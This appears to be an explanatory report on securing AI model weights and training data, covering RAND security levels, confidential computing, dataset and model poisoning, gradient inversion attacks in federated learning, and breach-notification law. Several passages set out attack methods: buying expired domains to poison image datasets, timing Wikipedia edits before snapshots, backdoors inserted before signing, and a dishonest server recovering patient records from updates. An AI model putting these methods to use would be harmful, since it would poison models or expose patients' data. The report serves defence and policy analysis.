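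AI companies have the same difficulty. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves in a year to about 5% of the weights' size. For a 2-terabyte model, that allows an average of about 3.2 kilobytes a second. A chatbot with 100,000 people reading answers at once, at ten words a second each and six bytes a word, would send 6 megabytes a second in ordinary answers alone. A thief with that much bandwidth could copy the weights in under four days.

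The company could instead divide the readers among 1,000 machines, each with a copy of the weights and a cap of 6 kilobytes a second. Copying the model from one machine would then take more than ten years. A thief who controlled all 1,000 could still copy a different part from each, so the company would also have to prevent one thief from controlling many machines.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts over limits on how much data people can take out. Some thought the limits would work without much harm to legitimate use, while others expected them to fail and cause severe disruption. They seem best suited to research, where people can often manage with small outputs. In RAND's example, 50 researchers may each take out 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need 167 years to remove a 2-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need more than three years. Compression would shorten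 these times, so RAND advises owners to plan as if their weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

Egress limits do very little to protect small models. Even at 100 kilobytes a second, an attacker could copy out a 50-megabyte credit-scoring model in about 8 minutes. Applying RAND's 5% rule to that model would allow 2.5 megabytes of output a year, or about 1,700 four-byte scores a day, which is too few for a busy lender. An adapter 128 times smaller than a 2-terabyte model, like the LoRA example in the Fireworks case, is about 16 gigabytes and could be copied out at that rate in under two days. Owners of such files have to rely on controlling who can open them and on deleting spare copies.

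### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps weights hidden even while a computer is using them, which ordinary encryption does not. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the machine can't read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that confidential computing can conceal a program, its inputs and its outputs, and prove which program produced a result.

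That proof relies on attestation. Suppose the hospital wants a provider to run its model without being able to copy it:

1. The provider's processor loads the program that will run the model into the protected area.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved.
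4. If they match, the hospital sends the key for the weights over a connection that only the protected area can decrypt.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, scores the patients and sends back only the scores.

An intruder who stole an administrator's password at the provider would then find only encrypted weights and patient data in the machine's memory. This could have protected some of what Fireworks lost, but not Uber's driving licences, which an intruder read from storage with valid credentials.

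Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is well written. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks weights, the processor will still sign its hash. RAND therefore recommends that specialists first audit the code and make sure it can output only the model's answers. Customers can still try to copy the model from those answers.

Physical access is a more fundamental problem. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing in 2024, but RAND noted that the versions for graphics processors, which run most large models, had no protection against physical attacks. Research in 2025 and 2026 has shown that attackers with access to a server's hardware can defeat some of confidential computing's protections, sometimes with inexpensive equipment. In the worst case, they obtain a key that signs attestations. They could then make an ordinary computer look like a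 protected one, and the model's owner would send it the key that decrypts the weights.

Companies buy confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust whoever operates the machine, but the operator has physical access to it. The technology therefore protects well against a remote intruder at an honest provider but less well against a dishonest provider or a state that can enter the building, so locks, guards and inspections still matter.

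### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who obtained two years' worth of secret improvements could match a result with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

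A company can't lock these ideas on one server because they exist in code, documents, slides and people's memories. Experts at RAND's workshop thought even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An egress limit wouldn't stop such a leak, because the idea can be conveyed in a few sentences.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes, including six new ones such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to talk too freely. Their main defense is compartments, which limit each person to part of the whole. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth separates the groups with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments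 or work remotely on the protected ideas, and researchers face travel restrictions and may have to live on site.

This would badly disrupt research, because many good ideas come from combining work in different areas. Stolen ideas are also less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief still needs data, computers and skilled engineers. A company might reasonably aim for level four for its weights and level two for its ideas. RAND based this study on 20 experts, ten of whom attended the May 2025 workshop in person. It has the same limits as the earlier study.

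### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Encryption and attestation depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so fixing a company's software would not remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

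On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

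Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. It is also unclear whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The secret findings are easy to confuse with two sets of results that Anthropic has published:

- In July, it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting stored data. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).
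- On 30 November, it released papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which the NSA still plans to use.

It can make sense to recommend post-quantum algorithms even days after publishing weaknesses in two of them. Johnson reports that those weaknesses are not serious enough to justify abandoning the algorithms, and the companies say the secret findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards at all. Still, the episode is a good reason to build systems that can change algorithms easily. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats that ability as the real measure of readiness.

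The weaknesses are probably in public-key methods, which computers use to agree on a secret key or to sign a file, though nobody has confirmed this. The recommended remedy is to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace those methods but not AES.

If so, an AES-encrypted checkpoint on the hospital's disk is probably still safe unless the hospital used an affected method to protect the AES key. Data in transit is a bigger worry because someone could record the hospital's uploads and keep them until a practical attack exists. By then the readmission model might be out of date, but the patients' diagnoses would still be sensitive. The hospital should therefore start by changing the encryption on the connections that carry patient records, since a later change will not protect uploads that have already been recorded.

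Attackers who could forge signatures could pass off a tampered package as genuine or fake an attestation. Owners may find it hard to replace the keys built into existing chips.

The intruders at Fireworks and its customers used valid credentials, so better encryption would not have prevented the main breaches of 2026. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to change critical systems earlier.

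### Where developers say they stand

In 2024, RAND named several urgent measures that frontier developers had not fully adopted, including keeping weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and running insider-threat programmes. As of late 2026, developers' public statements show that security has become a higher priority, but they do not show which security level the developers have reached.

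Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that they have "tightened security around our most capable models", but they do not describe the changes or compare them with RAND's levels. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security and partly to work on alignment (making models behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a significant loss of time for a company racing competitors, so the delay is evidence that Anthropic takes security seriously, though it does not show that the weights are now safe.

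Theft also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Someone who stole the weights could bypass that restriction.

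### Cost, research speed and unverified claims

The higher levels are expensive. At SL3, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. That minimum exceeds the entire staff of a 20-person start-up. At SL4, a team of 100 would cost $30 million a year before equipment, assuming $300,000 per person. RAND does not say who needs which level. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may find $30 million reasonable. The hospital would do better to spend its money on SL1 and SL2.

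Researchers object that SL3 generally forbids full access to model weights. Much of the popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work internally, needs that access, so the rule could slow down safety research as well as product development. RAND suggests giving researchers restricted software for routine work and an isolated room for anything that needs full access. This would preserve most kinds of research, but a team that could once test an idea in an afternoon might have to book the room first. In the 2026 study, the experts who wanted strict security mostly accepted that it had significant drawbacks, but disagreed with the others about whether the protection was worth them.

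Outsiders also can't easily check a company's claims about its security. RAND's advice makes this harder, because it says companies at SL4 should keep important details of their defences secret. Independent testers could solve much of this problem by publishing what access they started with and whether they reached the weights, without explaining how. RAND recommends outside testing from SL2 upwards, but does not require companies to publish the results.

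The cryptography findings raise the same objection. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". Anthropic and OpenAI, which are withholding their methods, reply that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Giving defenders time is a sensible reason to keep an attack secret, but a weaker reason not to name the affected algorithms, because a hospital needs those names to know which of its systems to change first.

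## Protecting data and models shared between organisations

An intruder used a supplier's credentials to steal driving licences held by Uber. Organisations that share data or models have to give partners access, so they also have to limit what a thief posing as a partner could do. They can restrict each partner's access and send less data, and recipients can check where files came from. Federated learning goes further by letting organisations train a model together without exchanging their records.

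### Keys that open less

A hospital might give its inference provider a key to read new patients' data from a storage bucket. The storage system checks each request against conditions that the hospital attached to the key. It can reject a request made with a genuine key if the request is for the wrong file, comes from the wrong network or arrives after the key has expired.

| Limit on the key | What it stops | What it leaves open |
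| --- | --- | --- |
| One dataset, read-only | Reading other data, or altering any | Copying that whole dataset |
| One network location | Use from the thief's own computer | Use from inside the provider's network |
| A life of one hour | Use of a key found in an old file | Theft of whatever credential obtains new keys |

Cursor had limited Fireworks's access to one bucket, but that bucket held working passwords, so the owner also has to check what is in the dataset. Plexal and GCSCC warn about connections that have more permissions than they need, and about undocumented connections that nobody monitors.

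With short-lived keys, the provider's program proves its identity, receives a temporary key and requests another when that one expires. A thief who steals a one-hour key after 40 minutes can still use it for 20 minutes, which is long enough to copy 120 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second. That is far more than the hospital's patient table. Short expiry times therefore do little against an intruder already inside the provider's systems, but they help much more with keys left in settings files, traces and backups.

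The hospital also needs its own log of what the provider reads, because the provider's log may be incomplete or arrive weeks late. If the provider normally reads 200 patients' rows a day, the hospital could block it at 1,000. A thief could still take almost 800 a day without being blocked, but copying 50,000 rows would take about two months.

Disconnecting a supplier is easier if staff have practised it. The hospital could cancel the provider's key on a quiet morning, confirm that access has stopped, and have the ward work without the score for an hour. This might reveal that the billing system uses the same key, or that temporary keys keep working until they expire. It is much better to find such problems before a breach, because during one staff may have to choose between cutting off a thief and keeping the ward running.

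### Sending less and deleting sooner

The hospital can limit what a breach at the supplier would expose by sending only the data the model needs. The readmission model uses 11 inputs, so the supplier doesn't need patients' names or addresses. The hospital can instead send a random number with each request and keep the list that links the numbers to patients.

The most detailed official advice on such measures is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends data masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic invented ones. This works well for testing software but can ruin training data. For example, if a program shuffles each column of a patient table separately, the shares of diabetics and readmissions stay the same, but the table loses the connection between diabetes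 and readmission that the model is supposed to learn.

Deleting data early limits how much a thief can take at any one time. A company that stores 1,000 chats a day holds 365,000 if it keeps them for a year, but 30,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. Backups often outlast the originals. One remedy the agencies list is cryptographic erasure, in which the owner encrypts the data and later destroys the key, making every copy encrypted with that key unreadable.

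The agencies also want owners to keep a permanent, signed record of every change to a dataset. This conflicts with deleting old data, which the agencies acknowledge owners may need to do when it is no longer relevant. An owner can do both by keeping only a hash of each old version.

Credentials are easiest to remove when a trace is recorded. The program that runs an AI agent has usually loaded the passwords the agent will use, so it can search for those exact strings and blank them out before saving the trace. A later scan is less reliable, and by then backups and suppliers may hold copies of the trace. The early search misses any password that a user types into a chat, so companies need the later scan too, and should change any credential it finds. A trace can still be sensitive after its credentials are removed. The NSA and its partners advise giving an AI system's output the same classification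 as its input, so a trace from an assistant that read a patient's chart needs the same protection as the chart.

### What hashes and signatures prove

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The agencies report that buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. If the publisher lists a hash of each picture beside its address, users can detect replaced pictures and discard them.

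A hash doesn't help if the content was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash. Wikipedia releases snapshots of its text twice a month at predictable times, so a vandal can insert false statements shortly before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to remove them. The poisoned file will still match its published hash. According to the agencies, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could make this harder by processing pages in a random order or by holding edits for review before each release.

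A digital signature adds the publisher's identity to the hash. Suppose a university laboratory publishes a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The laboratory computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. Three things could go wrong:

- Someone replaces the file on the download site. The hospital's check fails.
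- An intruder in the laboratory's release system adds a backdoor before the laboratory signs the file. The check succeeds.
- The laboratory unknowingly trains the model on poisoned data. The check succeeds.

In all three cases, the signature proves that the holder of the laboratory's key signed this exact file, but it does not prove that the model is safe. The key can also be stolen. LiteLLM kept its publishing credentials where a tampered scanner could read them, and a signing key stored there would have been just as exposed.

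The hospital should therefore test the signed model on its own patients, though a backdoor may stay hidden until its trigger appears. It should also choose a file format that stores only numbers, because some formats let a model file run code when a program opens it. Plexal and GCSCC point out that an attacker may also poison a model during fine-tuning, after it has passed its safety checks, so the hospital has to repeat the tests after each change.

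They also recommend an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. When a tampered package is reported, a hospital with a good inventory can find out in minutes whether it uses the affected version. But the inventory won't show that a component is malicious before somebody discovers the problem, and it leaves out anything the suppliers don't know about their products.

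### Where the advice differs

The three main sets of recommendations agree on vetting suppliers and building on ordinary security practice, but differ in emphasis. The NSA and its partners list ten practices and suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Such certification can't rule out poisoning that suppliers haven't discovered. Plexal and GCSCC report that organisations struggle to get any assurance from suppliers because there are few agreed measures or standards.

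Sherman argues in his Atlantic Council report that existing access controls, encryption and monitoring already address most risks to AI data, but that poisoned training data and backdoors need new methods of filtering and testing. He recommends matching each of his seven components to existing security standards, making policy for all the components together, and adopting a "Know Your Supplier" approach, modelled on the requirement that banks check who their customers are. For example, if a university website offers test data, users should ask whether the university made it or whether strangers can upload files there.

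Plexal and GCSCC give more attention to incentives and responsibility, including regulation and insurance, and they also cover AI agents. Sherman's decision to leave agents out looks like a serious weakness after the breaches at Cursor and Hugging Face.

There is little evidence of how widely organisations use these protections. Neither the agencies nor Plexal and GCSCC report how many organisations sign their datasets or keep inventories, and Sherman suspects that many have yet to adopt even long-established practices. In Plexal and GCSCC's small survey, 28%, or about five people, said their organisations had changed suppliers over trust or compliance. This shows some willingness to act on concerns about a supplier, but not which protections organisations use.

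The advice on federated learning also conflicts, though both views are fair. The agencies list it among techniques that protect privacy, while Plexal and GCSCC call it a "grey zone" because ordinary monitoring can't check the quality of each site's data or detect an attacker there.

### How federated learning works

Several hospitals may want to train a model on all their patients without putting the records in one place. In the usual form of federated learning:

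1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which lists how much each weight changed.
4. The server averages the updates, usually counting larger hospitals more, and sends out the improved model.
5. The hospitals repeat the process, often for hundreds of rounds.

Say a weight starts at 0.50. A hospital with 30,000 patients wants to raise it by 0.04, and one with 10,000 wants to raise it by 0.12. The weighted average is

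(3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.12) / 4 = 0.06,

so both begin the next round with 0.56.

When hospitals keep their patient records and send a server only model updates, someone who breaks into the server finds no patient table, and someone who breaks into a hospital gets only that hospital's records. The finished model can still leak information about its training data, as any model can, and the updates create a new risk.

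### How an update can reveal a patient

Gradient inversion means working out training records from an update. The gradient shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program uses it to decide how to adjust the weights. For logistic regression, one patient's gradient is

(prediction − outcome) × input

for each weight, and simply (prediction − outcome) for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives the input.

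Suppose all the weights start at zero, so the model gives everyone a 50% risk. A hospital trains on one patient, aged 70 with three earlier admissions, who did not come back. The gradient is 0.5 × 70 = 35 for age, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for admissions and 0.5 for the constant. The server divides 35 and 1.5 by 0.5 and recovers 70 and 3. The constant's positive gradient also reveals that the patient did not come back.

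If the update also includes a second patient, aged 50 with one earlier admission, who did not return either, the totals become 60, 2 and 1. The same division then gives a 60-year-old with two admissions, which matches neither patient. Mixing many patients in each update therefore offers some protection, but a dishonest server can undo it.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed how a server can recover individual records. The server sends a small neural network in which 1,000 neurons (units that each compute one number) calculate the same score for a record but switch on at different thresholds. By comparing two neighbouring neurons, the server isolates the records whose scores fall between their thresholds. If there is only one, the server can recover it by division. If there are several, it puts more thresholds in that gap in the next round.

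The attack recovered all 2,048 records of a dataset on Americans' incomes in 11 rounds. It includes an algebraic test that the attacker can use to identify correct records. After four rounds, an older method had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, but the attacker could not tell them apart. Such a test matters more for tables than for photographs, because an incorrectly reconstructed patient record can look plausible.

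Diana and colleagues assumed that each site took one training step per round on all its records, and that nobody inspected the model before training it. They did not test their attack against defences. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that sites can run on a model's weights before training. A thousand neurons with identical weights should be easy to notice, although an attacker might find a way to disguise them.

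### What an honest but curious server can see

Many federated systems are designed for a server that follows the procedure but may try to read the updates. To reconstruct a photograph from an update, the server starts with random noise, calculates the update that this noise would produce, and keeps adjusting the picture until the calculated update matches the one it received.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried to reconstruct training images from model updates under conditions that favoured the attacker, usually with one image per update and its label already known. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only one leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the update reduced that picture almost to noise. Three models that locate objects in photographs leaked nothing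 useful in normal training. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also found that the threat to practical systems is limited.

These results are reassuring about large image models, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them too heavily. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting and no tables of patient data. They warn that many medical-imaging models resemble the older, smaller designs that they attacked successfully. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software. Attackers may also have better tools than those tested. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an attack that uses a pretrained image generator to search only among realistic pictures, and Valadi and colleagues excluded this kind of help from their tests. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that other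 researchers have extended gradient inversion to large batches and to text.

### Secure aggregation and sabotage

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts. With 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C, they send:

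- A: 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
- B: 7 − 50 + 30 = −13
- C: 1 − 20 − 30 = −49

The random numbers cancel, and the server gets 74 − 13 − 49 = 12, the correct total. The three messages reveal nothing else about the updates.

With only two hospitals, either can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. With more, the server could find one hospital's update if all the others helped it. A dishonest server might also apply the thresholds from Diana and colleagues' attack to the total, which looks like an update from one larger hospital. It might then recover records without knowing which hospital they came from.

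Hiding the updates also makes sabotage harder to catch. If three hospitals want to raise a weight by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 and a saboteur sends 5, the average is about 1.29. A server with access to all four numbers can use the median, 0.055, instead, but it cannot do this if it receives only the total. Even when the server has every update, an unusual one may come from an honest participant. A children's hospital's update may differ greatly from those of general hospitals, and Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, explain that such differences make malicious updates harder to identify.

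### Encryption and noise in a Swedish experiment

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) compared two protections on records of 660,427 people from four Swedish counties. The models used ten inputs to predict heart attack or heart failure within four years. One version used homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up updates without decrypting them. In another, each site applied differential privacy to its update before sending it.

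The table gives each model's AUC for ranking people who fell ill above those who did not.

| Training method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All data in one place | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Federated | 0.663 | 0.680 |
| Federated, encrypted updates | 0.664 | 0.686 |
| Federated, noisy updates | 0.623 | 0.657 |

The first three rows differ by no more than the results varied between test sets, so neither federation nor encryption clearly reduced accuracy. Adding noise did reduce it. The noisy logistic regression identified only 1.8% of the people who later fell ill, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary federated version. The researchers had also set ε to 10,000, far too high for the noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They used ε = 1 for the neural network, but added noise in each of 250 rounds. Privacy losses accumulate across rounds, so the guarantee for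 the whole run is weaker than ε = 1.

In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) describe the same difficulty with medical images, where uniform noise either reduces accuracy or protects too little. They propose adding more noise to the most sensitive parts of each image.

Encryption increased the neural network's training time from about 10.5 hours with ordinary federated learning to 17.7 hours. Training took seven seconds when all the data was in one place. Each encrypted update took up 5.4 megabytes, although the network had only 66 adjustable numbers. This overhead is manageable for a small risk score but a serious obstacle for a large model. The sites also shared the decryption key, so any site that obtained another's encrypted update could read it.

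Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, but did not try to extract anyone's records. They also created the sites' datasets by dividing up a national one. Their experiment shows that the technology runs over the public internet on separately managed computers, but four real health services would also have to agree on how to code diagnoses and who runs the server.

### Two hospitals and a regulator

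Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, considered using federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return within 30 days, almost the same purpose as the invented hospital's. In 2022 they reviewed the plan with Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY. IMY concluded that exchanging models would disclose personal data, because either provider could extract some of the other's through membership inference or model inversion, though it called this "cumbersome". The pilot used no real personal data, according to IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), so the conclusion was a judgement about what an attacker could do, not the result of an attack.

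Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result, and see this as an example of what happens when nobody can say how likely an attack is. They add that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to such technology. A follow-up study, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, found homomorphic encryption promising. Encryption would hide the updates from an outside server, but IMY was worried about what the other hospital could learn. With only two participants, either could subtract its own update from the decrypted total to get the other's. Adding more hospitals would make it harder to isolate any one hospital's contribution, though the finished model could still leak information about patients at all of them.

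## What the law requires when a model is stolen

Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that two hospitals would disclose patients' data just by exchanging models. On that reasoning, a thief who copies a hospital's model may be taking patients' data, and the hospital may have to report the theft. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen credential to get into the systems of the company that hosts the invented hospital's readmission model. The intruder might copy only the weights, or might also copy the names, diagnoses and scores of 20,000 patients.

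### The theft with patient records

The first version is an ordinary data breach. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the "controller", because it decides what the data is for, and the hosting company is its "processor". In the United States, both have duties under HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy.

| Where | Who tells whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
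| EU | Hosting company tells the hospital | Without undue delay |
| EU | Hospital tells the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU | Hospital tells patients | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| US | Hosting company tells the hospital | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days |
| US | Hospital tells patients | The same |
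| US | Hospital tells the federal health department | The same for 500 or more patients; otherwise early in the next year |
| US | Hospital tells local news media | The same, if more than 500 patients live in one state |

The European 72-hour reporting period starts when the hospital learns of the breach. If the hosting company finds the theft on 1 March and calls the hospital at noon on 4 March, the hospital has until noon on 7 March to report it. It can report in stages, so it need not know by then how many patients the breach affected. The hosting company must notify the hospital without "undue delay", but the two could disagree about what that means, so a careful hospital sets a notification deadline in hours in the contract.

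American patients may wait much longer. The hosting company can use up to 60 days and the hospital another 60, so a letter could arrive 120 days after somebody discovered the theft. (The second period doesn't start afresh if the company legally acts as the hospital's agent.)

Both systems relax these duties for encrypted data that the thief can't read. The exception wouldn't help here, because encryption does not stop an intruder with a valid credential.

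American states also have their own breach laws, most of which list the kinds of data they cover. In California, a company must notify people if a thief gets their name together with an item such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number or medical information. Since January 2026 it has had 30 days to do so. If the hospital had sent random numbers instead of names, the stolen diagnoses would generally not meet California's definition. HIPAA might not apply either, since it allows hospitals to treat records as de-identified once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier, and a list of diagnosis and procedure codes contains none of them. The GDPR would still apply because the hospital can link the numbers to its patients, even though the risk that a neighbour recognises a patient's row is the same in Europe and America.

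The theft also raises the question of whether security was adequate before it happened. Article 32 of the GDPR requires measures that match the risk of the processing, as the EU training text *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* explains. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to show it was adequate. A hospital that had limited the hosting company's key to one dataset and kept its own log would be in a much better position to show this than one that had done neither.

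The European Commission has proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report a breach to the authority, and requiring a report only when the risk is high. These changes were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The model alone under the GDPR

If the thief takes only the weights, the GDPR's duties depend on whether the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024. It refused to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. A model qualifies only if two things are very unlikely:

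- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators are to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. "Anyone else" includes unintended third parties who get hold of the model. The hospital might have decided that its model was anonymous because nurses saw only "high" or "low", but a thief with the weights can calculate exact probabilities. The hospital would have to reassess whether the model is anonymous given the thief's access to the weights.

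The result depends on the type of model. A logistic regression fitted to 30,000 patients, with no input that singles out one person, would probably pass. A random forest that still stores its training counts would probably fail, as would a language model fine-tuned on doctors' notes that still contained names. The theft is a personal data breach only if the model fails, and the hospital must then report it within 72 hours unless harm to patients is unlikely.

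Seventy-two hours is a short time for a privacy test, especially of a large neural network, so the hospital should run the tests before it uploads the model and keep the results. The Board also expects this documentation, and a hospital without it may be unable to show that its model is anonymous.

Deciding whom to warn is harder than in an ordinary breach. The people at risk are those whose records were used to train the model, and they may not be the patients the ward has since used it to score. The hospital may also be unable to tell which people in the training data the model exposes. The GDPR allows a public announcement when writing to each person would take disproportionate effort.

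In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a different view from the Board, arguing in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data because they break text into fragments and learn relationships between the fragments. If that is right, copying a large language model's weights is never a personal data breach. The extraction experiments make this hard to accept as a general rule, because a passage that a model reproduces can harm a person however the model stores it. Hamburg's position is more convincing for the many models that reproduce almost nothing about any individual. The Board's opinion guides regulators, but a court could decide differently.

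American law has no equivalent opinion. State laws list items such as account numbers and fingerprints, but not model weights. A patient could argue that a model that reproduces a name and a diagnosis discloses both, but the hospital would normally have no clear duty to notify patients just because someone copied the file.

### Security rules that do not depend on personal data

The hosting company may still have to report the theft even if only the model was stolen. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many hospitals and cloud companies to report significant incidents to national cyber-security authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. For cloud providers, a 2024 regulation defines significant incidents to include suspected attacks that compromise the confidentiality of data stored for the service. A customer's model weights are also data, so the hosting company would probably have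 to report their theft if it counts as a cloud provider and is large enough for the directive to cover it. The report would go to the authority, so patients might still not learn of the theft.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have cybersecurity suited to its purpose, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and "confidentiality attacks". A readmission score that doctors use to choose treatment may count as a medical device, and medical devices that need approval from an outside body are high-risk. A score used only to plan next month's beds might not be high-risk.

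*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed these duties when it amended the Act in July. According to Leaseurope (2026), the high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses and medical devices among the products. If the theft happened in December 2026, Article 15 would not yet apply to either kind of system, but the GDPR's security duty would.

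Article 15 also concerns how providers build and maintain the system, and doesn't require providers to announce a theft. The Act's separate reporting rule covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental-rights law. Copying a readmission model would not normally cause any of these by itself.

Developers of the largest general-purpose models face stricter rules, which have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for any such model with "systemic risk", and for the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, serious cybersecurity breaches include the removal of weights, and signatories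 should report them within five days. This is the clearest European rule on the theft of a model itself, but it doesn't cover models as small as a hospital's risk score.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is also about the largest models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

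6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a hospital model with 50 million weights on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and the legal threshold is over 300 million times higher.

Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, such as one of RAND's levels. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. SB 53 also does not define "unreleased," so a company could argue that the word excludes a model that customers already use online,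 even if nobody outside the company has its weights.

Under California law, unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

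Suppose a thief copies a frontier model in March, and in September someone uses the copy in an attack that injures people. Under this part of the definition, the developer has nothing to report until September, and it may never learn that its model was involved. Any report would come after the attack, too late to give a warning when it would have been most useful.

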